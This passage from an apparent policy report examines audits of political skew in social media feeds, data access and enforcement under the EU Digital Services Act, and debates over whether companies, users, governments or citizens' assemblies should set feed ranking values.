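Real users donate data by installing a browser extension or passing on records they have downloaded. These volunteers may differ from other users, and some posts may disappear before researchers can collect them. Donations also only record what happened, whereas the browser-extension experiments could identify causes because they changed feeds at random.

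Published code is most useful for checking explicit rules, such as a boost for authors who pay. Outsiders can't tell from the code alone whether a trained model has learned that one party's posts attract more replies.

### Why a skewed feed doesn't prove a biased algorithm

Suppose Party A won 20% of the vote, but half of the political posts in a test account's feed support it. The platform might be favouring the party, but Party A's supporters might post more than other people, its campaign might run hundreds of fan pages, or users might watch its videos for longer.

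One way to separate these causes is to compare the party's share at successive stages. The figures here are invented:

| What researchers count | Party A's share | Likely reason for the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | 20% | – |
| Political posts by ordinary users | 22% | Supporters post slightly more |
| All political posts, including fan pages | 35% | Campaign effort |
| Top posts by predicted reactions alone | 45% | User interest |
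| Posts in the actual feed | 50% | Something else in the ranking |

Supply, campaigning and predicted reactions account for 25 points of the 30-point gap. The remaining 5 might still result from a rule that ignores party, such as a boost for paying accounts, if Party A's supporters pay more often. The decisive test compares posts that support different parties but have the same predicted reactions and the same treatment under such rules. If their ranks still differ systematically, the algorithm is probably treating the parties differently.

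A test account reveals only the bottom row. The second and third rows require a nearly complete count of public posts and a way to recognize campaign accounts, and the fourth requires the platform's own predictions. As a partial substitute, Milli's and Gauthier's teams compared ranked feeds with chronological ones. This comparison shows what the ranking changes, but not whether it does so because users respond to the posts it raises or because the platform favours a party.

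The stages also influence one another. If an earlier ranking led people to follow Party A, their reactions now will look like independent interest.

### Audits of the US and German elections

Democracy Reporting International's *Political Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* reviews studies of the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election, including one of the organization's own. It concludes that feeds tended to show right-leaning or far-right posts even to accounts that gave little or no sign of a political preference. The pattern was strong on X, visible on TikTok and weak on Instagram.

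The largest study of X, from the University of Southern California, used 120 test accounts, split equally into left-leaning, right-leaning, centrist and neutral groups. The accounts collected more than 9 million tweets over six weeks. The neutral accounts, which followed nobody, saw a disproportionate share of right-leaning posts. But X also drew heavily on a small group of very popular accounts. If most of those leaned right, showing newcomers whatever was popular would have had the same effect.

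Another study found that views of Elon Musk's posts rose sharply after he endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July 2024. Republican-leaning accounts also gained views relative to Democratic ones, though the pattern was less consistent for likes and retweets. The researchers suggested that X might have changed its algorithm. But Trump had survived an assassination attempt that same day, which would have drawn attention to Republicans under almost any ranking algorithm.

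Researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi ran 323 audit experiments on TikTok. Republican-aligned accounts received 11.8% more recommendations matching their own party than Democratic-aligned accounts did, while Democratic-aligned accounts saw about 7.5% more content from the opposing party. Republican videos might have been more numerous or more popular, so these results don't establish favouritism.

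The German studies give clearer hints of causes other than the algorithm. AlgorithmWatch and the Digital Forensic Research Lab found that Alice Weidel, a leader of the far-right AfD, gained a lot of engagement on X after her exchanges with Musk, especially from English-language accounts. They found no wider gain for her party and no evidence that X systematically suppressed its opponents. On TikTok, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue trained 13 accounts, and nine of them saw AfD-related content first. Nearly all of that content came from fan pages, whereas the first posts for other parties typically came from official accounts. Campaigning by AfD supporters may therefore explain part of the skew.

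Global Witness had its test accounts engage equally with posts from four major parties, and TikTok and X still recommended disproportionate amounts of AfD content. The accounts' own interests therefore can't explain the skew. Other users' interests still could, because a model trained on millions of users may recommend AfD videos simply because they hold attention.

In Democracy Reporting International's own study, five accounts with different political leanings collected 1,000 videos from TikTok and Instagram in five days. With so few accounts, an apparent effect of political leaning may only reflect differences between individual accounts. The review lists small samples, short durations and unrealistic behaviour as weaknesses of this kind of research.

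Several teams found a rightward skew on X and TikTok, so the finding is fairly credible for these two elections. Their agreement is much weaker evidence about the cause, because test accounts all have the same limitations. Democracy Reporting International argues that a persistent skew could be a systemic risk if it polarizes or radicalizes people, but doesn't claim that the DSA requires political balance. It wants platforms to identify what produces the skew, which is sensible because the right remedy depends on the cause. Removing fake accounts would help against manipulation but wouldn't change a formula that rewards anger.

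### Romania's 2025 election

ApTI, a Romanian digital rights group, studied Facebook, Instagram and TikTok during the rerun of the country's annulled presidential election (EDRi, *How recommender algorithms threaten election integrity*, 2026). It used four new accounts on phones restored to factory settings, with GPS and Wi-Fi off. Three accounts posed as adults and followed only the candidates' official accounts. The fourth posed as a minor and followed only educational and gaming content. None of the four posted, liked or shared anything.

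The adult accounts' feeds contained about as much political content from personal accounts they didn't follow as from the candidates they did. The amount of political content did not fall during the silence period, when campaigning was illegal. In the minor's TikTok feed, 80% of posts in that period had a political message.

ApTI overstates its findings for the adult accounts when it concludes that the algorithms constantly overrode users' explicit preferences. Someone who follows only presidential candidates has shown an interest in politics, and a recommender would normally show them more political content. The result for the minor's account is more troubling, because nothing the account followed suggested an interest in politics. But this is only one account, and a new account may be shown whatever is popular in the country that week.

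The silence-period result has a similar gap. People probably talk about politics more just before they vote, so political posts could fill more of a feed even if the ranking hadn't changed. Comparing the feed with all public posts from the same days would show whether TikTok amplified political posts or only reflected an increase in posting. Researchers would also have to separate illegal campaigning from news and ordinary conversation. Even if TikTok didn't amplify politics, it could have done more to keep campaign material out of recommendations, as X tries to do with its filter for Brazil's electoral law.

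### What TikTok's risk report measures

Platforms have the predictions and viewing records that outside auditors lack, so their yearly risk reports could fill many of these gaps. TikTok's 2025 report covers "Concentrated Content", which is videos that its rules permit but whose themes may harm people who see many of them. The Commission's rabbit-hole case concerns the same risk. TikTok's main remedy is a set of "dispersion" models, which avoid recommending a series of similar videos on these themes.

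As Isola explains, TikTok includes this risk in a broader category that also covers extended use and dangerous challenges. It rates the category's severity as medium-high and its probability as "likely". It rates the overall risk as medium-high before any remedies and medium after them. To support the lower rating, TikTok cites its removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges.

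Removal counts can't show whether dispersion works, because dispersion limits repetition among videos that TikTok allows. Suppose TikTok removes 10,000 videos that encourage self-harm, and a teenager watches 40 permitted videos about loneliness in one evening. If dispersion had cut the 40 to five, the removal count would still be 10,000. A better measure would compare how often randomly chosen users with and without dispersion receive, say, five similar videos within an hour. TikTok doesn't disclose how much repetition it tolerates, only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

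Documents from US lawsuits suggest that companies know much more than they report. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, compared TikTok's and Meta's risk reports with such documents. Very few minors used safety tools such as break reminders and parental controls (under 2% for many tools). TikTok's leaders had initially required that new screen-time tools reduce use by no more than 5%, and Meta had correctly predicted that 99% of teenagers wouldn't use an optional break reminder. Plaintiffs selected many of the released excerpts, so the evidence may be incomplete, but it shows that the companies could have measured whether their remedies worked.

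Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive progress between the first and second rounds of reports in how platforms handle risks to elections and civic discourse.

The DSA also requires very large platforms to pay for independent audits every year. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026) report in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* that auditors have mostly checked procedures. X received the only critical report of the first round and then switched auditors.

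### Access to data under Article 40

Researchers have lost some of their tools. In 2023, X ended free academic access to its API, a channel through which software requests data. A year later, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Article 40 of the DSA, however, gives researchers a legal right to data from very large platforms, by two routes.

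The first route covers public data, such as posts and their numbers of likes, for research on systemic risks in the EU. The second covers internal data and has been open since 29 October 2025. A national regulator must approve each researcher. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 and were still assessing them, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The second route could eventually provide the predicted reactions needed to separate user interest from favouritism.

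Public data can be incomplete too. For *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) ran one test account on Instagram before the 2024 US election and one on TikTok before the 2025 German election. They collected more than 4,000 posts and tried to retrieve them through the platforms' official research tools. The tools returned about 75% of the TikTok posts and 50% of the Instagram ones.

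The Instagram figure is out of date because it reflects a rule that excluded accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers. Meta has since lowered the minimum to 100 followers, which would exclude only 2.47% of the posts in the sample.

Disappearing posts are a more lasting problem. A week after the TikTok collection ended, 79% of the non-political posts were still online, but only 54% of the political ones were. If one party's posts disappear faster than another's, a researcher who counts posts later may find a skew that users didn't see, or miss one they did.

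The tools also leave out much of what platforms send to users' devices. Instagram sends 236 pieces of data with a single post, but Meta's research API provides only 100 of them. The missing ones appear to include labels for demotion and fact-checks, though Bekavac and Mayer had to infer what each piece of data meant from its name. According to *TikTok's Research API* (2025), TikTok can also monitor everything that non-academic researchers do in the virtual workspace it provides, even when they are investigating TikTok.

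### The cases against X, Meta and TikTok

In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million over researchers' access to data. The Commission found that X defined eligible researchers too narrowly, handled applications badly, limited how much data researchers could get and for how long, and prohibited them by contract from collecting public data themselves. X had argued that some data were too sensitive to share, although it sold equivalent access to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

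On 16 July 2026, the Commission accepted X's plan to fix these problems (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X promised free access for eligible researchers, faster decisions on applications and new terms that don't forbid them from scraping public data (collecting it automatically from the site). It has six months to make the changes and must then submit an outside audit.

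The European Board for Digital Services had judged the plan insufficient, particularly its provisions for the audit. The Commission clarified several points in response but accepted the plan anyway. Bekavac and Palmieri add that X promised "appropriate volumes of data" without defining them, and that X could still block scraping technically even if its contract no longer forbids it. They propose that the auditor compare what researchers can retrieve with what users see, which would be a much better test than checking that X has an application form.

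In October 2025, the Commission also issued preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. Neither case appears to have ended by early December 2026. Meta's 30 November commitments cover reporting and appeals but leave the findings on data access unresolved, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*. TikTok settled a separate case about its advertising archive in December 2025, but the investigation into its data access was still open at that point, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*.

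## Who should decide which values a feed serves?

An audit can show that a feed favours one party or rewards insults, but not what the feed should favour instead. Companies make most of the decisions about what feeds favour today. Users, governments or citizens' assemblies could make more of them, unless a feed can be neutral, in which case no one would need to choose its values.

### Could a feed be neutral?

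The chronological feed is the usual candidate for a neutral one. Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, orders almost all its feeds chronologically, and its users often describe this as "not using an algorithm", according to *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025). One user interviewed for that study liked the order because nobody had manipulated it.

Sorting a feed by time is also a ranking rule, and it favours people who post often. In the simulation by Pisani and colleagues, an account's visibility in a chronological feed is strictly proportional to how much it posts. If a user follows a neighbour who posts once a day and a campaign that posts 39 times a day, the campaign supplies 39 of every 40 posts from the two accounts.

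News outlets post more than ordinary accounts do, which is probably why Milli and colleagues found them much more dominant in Twitter's chronological timeline than in its engagement-based one. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of Twitter before it became X, also found that news organizations and official accounts lost most from engagement ranking, while provocateurs and influencers gained. Someone who wants citizens to see more news may prefer the chronological timeline, but it also favours some people over others.

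A chronological feed is not necessarily more balanced either. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) found that Twitter's algorithmic timeline showed people less news than the chronological one, but the news came from sources that were less extreme and further from the user's own ideology.

A chronological feed is neutral in a narrower sense, because users can predict it and the company can't quietly adjust it to favour a viewpoint. That is a good reason to offer one, but a chronological feed isn't right for everybody. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) calls the choice between today's default feeds and chronological ones false, because many better designs exist. Choosing among those designs requires a goal. As Stray and colleagues point out, a rule against recommending false news doesn't determine which true stories a system should recommend.

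### The case for and against companies

Companies have practical advantages. They can see every post, test a change on millions of people and reverse it within hours if it goes wrong. Competing companies can also try different values, and a user who dislikes one feed can switch to another, at least if her friends will move too.

Companies have a large financial stake in who decides which values a feed serves. Cunningham and colleagues cite a Facebook test in which a roughly chronological feed cut time spent by 3% after ten days, and time spent was still falling when the test ended. In the 2020 election experiments, such feeds cut average time by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Meta would risk losing up to a fifth of its users' time if it made them the default.

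This stake is also a reason to doubt companies' claims about what is feasible. Meta told the Dutch court in the Bits of Freedom case that changing its feed settings would take at least six to twelve months. According to the DSA Observatory, it made the changes about three months after the ruling, although around 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March.

Another risk of concentrated ownership is that one person's preferences can affect everybody's feed. Milli and colleagues' data suggest that Elon Musk's posts received unusually high amplification compared with posts from other accounts, though Musk denied this.

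### Letting users set the weights

Users know things about their own needs that a central rule can't capture. For example, some people never want to see misinformation, while others want to know which false stories their relatives are reading so they can discuss them.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built a feed that ranks posts by the user's own values. They used the latest version of Schwartz's theory, which arranges 19 basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and tolerance, have similar motivations, while values on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict.

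The language model GPT-4o scores each post from 0 to 6 on every value, and the user gives each value a weight from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more). The post's total is:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉

Each v is the post's score on a value, and each w is the user's weight for that value. Suppose the council summary scores 4 for responsibility, the insult scores 5 for power, and all their other scores are zero. A user who sets responsibility to 1 and power to −0.5 gives the summary 4 points and the insult −2.5. Another user who sets power to 1 and leaves the other weights at zero gives the summary 0 and the insult 5, so the insult comes first.

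GPT-4o's scores were, on average, 0.95 points away from the consensus of human raters, slightly closer than an individual rater's 1.07. But the scale gives a post attacking a value 0, the same as a post unrelated to it. Increasing the weight on "tolerance" therefore raises tolerant posts but can't distinguish a bigoted post from an unrelated one.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could recognize when their own X feeds had been ranked by their values. In the first experiment, 141 Americans completed a questionnaire about their values, then compared four pairs of feeds. One feed in each pair kept X's order, and the other ranked posts by a single value that the participant held strongly. Participants identified the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognized it about 90% of the time when the value was caring, but only 47%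 when it was "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting others.

In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. They could move up to one, two, three, four, five or all 19, depending on their group. They picked out their own feed 63.4% of the time overall, 72.6% if they moved one slider and 61.5% if they moved more.

These percentages overstate how often people recognized their feed, because people who can't tell the feeds apart will still be right half the time. If everyone who was unsure guessed, people truly recognized their feed in about 45% of trials with one value and 23% with several. The difference between one value and several comes from an exploratory analysis (p = 0.02), and the test for a steady decline with each extra slider was not significant.

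People can't easily correct a setting if they don't notice what it does. Stray and colleagues warn that even placebo controls, which change nothing, may make users more satisfied. A platform could therefore satisfy users with sliders that give them no control over their feeds.

People's choices were fairly public-spirited. Among the 47 who could move every slider, the new feeds strengthened values such as caring and equality much more than wealth and power. The order of the new feeds was almost unrelated to that of X's feed, with a rank correlation of 0.06. But each person used the sliders in only one session, so nobody knows whether they would keep such a feed when tired after work. One person in a related interview study cared about nature but turned that value down, because on X "people are just going to amplify the worst part of it."

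### Feeds from third parties

Few people will want to manage 19 sliders. Middleware is software from outside the platform that ranks or moderates posts for users, so they can choose a provider they trust instead of setting the weights themselves. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) gives the examples of a civil rights organization that ranks posts with racial justice in mind and a news source that adds fact-checks. Speakers of a minority language could also build a feed without persuading a platform that they are a profitable market. Governments would find it harder to pressure many providers than a few platforms.

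Bluesky has allowed outsiders to build feeds since 2023. Its team wrote in *Bluesky and the AT Protocol* (2024) that it wanted "an open and diverse marketplace of algorithms". When a user opens one of these feeds, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to the provider's server, which returns a ranked list of posts. One provider, described in *Paper Skygest* (2026), recommends academic papers and averaged 1,029 visitors a day up to September 2025.

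That is far more than most custom feeds attract. Zhou and colleagues analysed 88,302 of them and found that about 44% had no subscribers. The rest had a median of three subscribers, and only 121 feeds had more than 1,000. Bluesky doesn't reveal who has pinned a feed, so the researchers had to count likes instead, and the true numbers may be higher. Unpaid hobbyists run the feeds, mostly by matching keywords, and they lack Bluesky's detailed data on user behaviour.

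Custom feeds also favour some authors over others. *Whose Posts Get Ranked* (2026) compared posts with identical text and found that in 33% of the matched sets, a feed listed one copy and left out another. When the copies had appeared within 30 minutes of each other, authors new to a feed were 27 percentage points less likely to have their copy listed. A user who switches from a platform's ranking to a community's may therefore still get a ranking that favours insiders, though different ones.

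### How many people change the default

Among the X users Gauthier and colleagues recruited in 2023, 76% were using the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. In 2016, only about 2% of users had opted out of Twitter's new ranked timeline, according to *Twitter algorithmic timeline opt out rate*, a report from The Verge. Users in 2016 had to find a checkbox in the account settings to opt out, whereas in 2023 they could switch between two tabs.

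The two groups of users differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the tabs caused the difference. Optional controls can also fail almost completely. Meta found that about 99% of teenagers ignored its break reminder. A legal right to a lasting choice of feed helps the people who use it, but whoever sets the default still decides for most of the others.

### What individual choice can't secure

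Even if everyone chose their feed carefully, the result might not be a good public debate. Politicians write based on what succeeds with their whole audience, so one person choosing a calm feed does little to change what they write.

Suppose the default feed shows an insult to 10% of its users and a reasoned post to 6%, while a calmer feed does the reverse. If 24% of people choose the calmer feed, the insult still reaches 9.0% of the public and the reasoned post 7.0%. A politician who wants the largest audience will keep writing insults until half the public has switched. The politics that results also affects the people who chose the calmer feed.

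People also need to know about some of the same events to have a shared debate. If every resident reasonably prefers football to council reports, each feed can satisfy its user while almost nobody learns that the council plans to close a school.

Supporters of user control can reply that adults have a right not to listen. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues take this right seriously but suggest a compromise, letting a democratic process limit how far users can turn a value up or down. For example, nobody could set tolerance lower than it is in the feed of a user at the tenth percentile. That would preserve some common ground, but people would still have to agree on the percentile and on which values should have a minimum.

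### When governments choose the values

A law can change every large feed at once, without waiting for half the public to switch. Voters can also remove a government, but not the owner of X. The danger is that politicians would make rules about posts that criticize them.

The tools for demoting anti-democratic posts could easily be misused. In Jia and colleagues' method, a language model applies written definitions of eight attitudes to posts. Suppose a government postpones an election and its opponents call for a general strike. If an official added "encouraging people to defy the authorities" to the definition of undemocratic practices, the same software would push the strike posts far down every feed, and the people who wrote them probably wouldn't notice.

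Even the original definitions could cover some of these posts. An angry supporter of the strike might express hostility towards the governing party, refuse to cooperate with it, distrust other people and reject the official version of events. Those are four of the eight attitudes, so a post expressing all four would count as hostile under the Piccardi experiment's rule.

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that a state could use their method to impose values on its people, much as China's rules already require platforms to promote approved values. They suggest that users could re-rank feeds privately on their own devices, and that auditors could use the same classifiers to detect which values a platform is promoting.

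Legal safeguards would need to cover each step at which an official could interfere:

- The law could make platforms assess and reduce risks, as the DSA does, while forbidding officials to write the classifier's definitions or set its penalties.
- An independent court could approve any order against particular content, for a limited time, and platforms could publish every government request, including informal ones.
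- Authors could receive notice and a right to appeal whenever a platform demotes their posts for political content, even if it does so through the ranking formula. Article 17 of the DSA probably doesn't go that far.
- Auditors could give the classifier pairs of posts with the same wording, one aimed at the government and one at the opposition, and publish any difference in scores.

The last test is easy to run and would expose the crudest bias, although a government could still choose definitions that sound impartial but mostly affect its opponents. These safeguards would do little if the ruling party controls the courts and the regulator. In such a country, it would be safer for a platform not to build any system for demoting political posts.

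### Assemblies of citizens

Unlike platforms and politicians, randomly chosen citizens have no advertising revenue to protect or election to win. In an assembly, they can also hear evidence and consider the public as a whole, which people adjusting their own feeds have little reason to do. Meta has tried this approach five times since 2022, in what it calls community forums.

The first, described in Meta's *Our Community Forum on Climate Misinformation*, involved 257 people from Brazil, France, India, Nigeria and the United States. They considered posts that might mislead people about climate change but contained no claim that fact-checkers could debunk. Over three days, they heard from experts, discussed the problem and voted on four options: informing users, reducing the posts' spread, banning them or doing nothing.

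Participants in all five countries most favored informing users, according to the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a consultancy that Meta hired to run the forum. They generally opposed demotion because they thought it would reduce discussion. BIT admits that it hadn't told them how well each option was likely to work, so they chose labels and information without knowing whether these would help.

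They also chose something Meta was already supposed to be doing. Platformer's *Facebook's big new experiment in governance* reports that Meta had promised to label climate misinformation, but a watchdog checked posts promoting articles from leading climate-denial publishers and found labels on only about half.

The second forum, in December 2022, was much larger, with 6,488 participants from 32 countries by Meta's count. They discussed bullying in virtual reality, especially in members-only spaces. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which designed the process, surveyed participants and a comparison group before and after a weekend of discussion. The table shows support among participants.

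| Proposal for members-only spaces | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Give platforms access to video from these spaces | 59% | 71% |
| Make spaces with repeated bullying less visible | 53% | 63% |
| Make their creators take a course on moderation | 67% | 78% |
| Remove such spaces | 39% | 43% |

Here most people accepted a form of demotion, which the climate forum had opposed. Unlike most sceptical posts about climate policy, repeated bullying has identifiable victims. An assembly's verdict on demotion in one case is therefore a poor guide to what people would want in another.

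Neither result bound the company. Meta (2022) said the climate forum had "helped inform" its approach, and it told BIT about several related efforts, including a tool for adding trusted climate information to comment threads. Meta also says the second forum contributed directly to a feature that automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds, although the discussion had focused on private ones. BIT found that participants' support for using such forums again depended on Meta acting on what they said.

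Meta's other three forums, held from 2023 to 2025, were about generative AI and AI agents, and their samples shrank from 1,545 people to 887 and then 503. Meta lists no forum on how Facebook ranks political posts, or on its decision to replace US fact-checkers. A company that chooses the questions can consult people sincerely and still keep the most important decisions to itself. A regulator could correct this by choosing the question and requiring the company to adopt the assembly's recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing.

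### When a region disagrees with itself

In the earlier example of a protest against a national holiday, suppose that nine in ten people in the region celebrate the day and the rest belong to a minority that mourns on it. The protest is peaceful, but most residents would like to see fewer posts calling for it, and the government wants those posts removed.

An assembly might not settle this fairly. Meta's forums divide people into groups of eight to ten. If organizers assigned people at random, between 35% and 43% of the groups would have no member of the minority, so many participants would never hear the minority's case from someone affected. Organizers could recruit extra members of the minority and report their votes separately. Even then, the assembly shouldn't have the power to take away the minority's right to speak.

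A global platform would do better to treat the disagreement as several decisions. It should remove threats against the protesters even if the threats are popular, because the right to protection from violence doesn't depend on how many people support it. Residents who dislike the protest posts could hide them from their own feeds, but the platform shouldn't demote the posts for everyone just because the majority finds them offensive. Matters that don't threaten anyone's rights, such as how much local news the default feed contains, are more suitable for a regional assembly to decide.

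If the government objects, the platform could insist on a written order based on a published law, and challenge the order in court if it seems to violate the constitution or international human rights law. If the platform loses, it could hide the post only in that country.

The hardest case is a country whose laws clearly forbid a minority's protest. The platform can obey, refuse and risk a ban, or leave. Refusing or leaving could deprive the minority of one of its few ways to reach the public. If the platform obeys, it should put a notice where the post was instead of quietly demoting it, so that readers at least know the government has hidden something from them.
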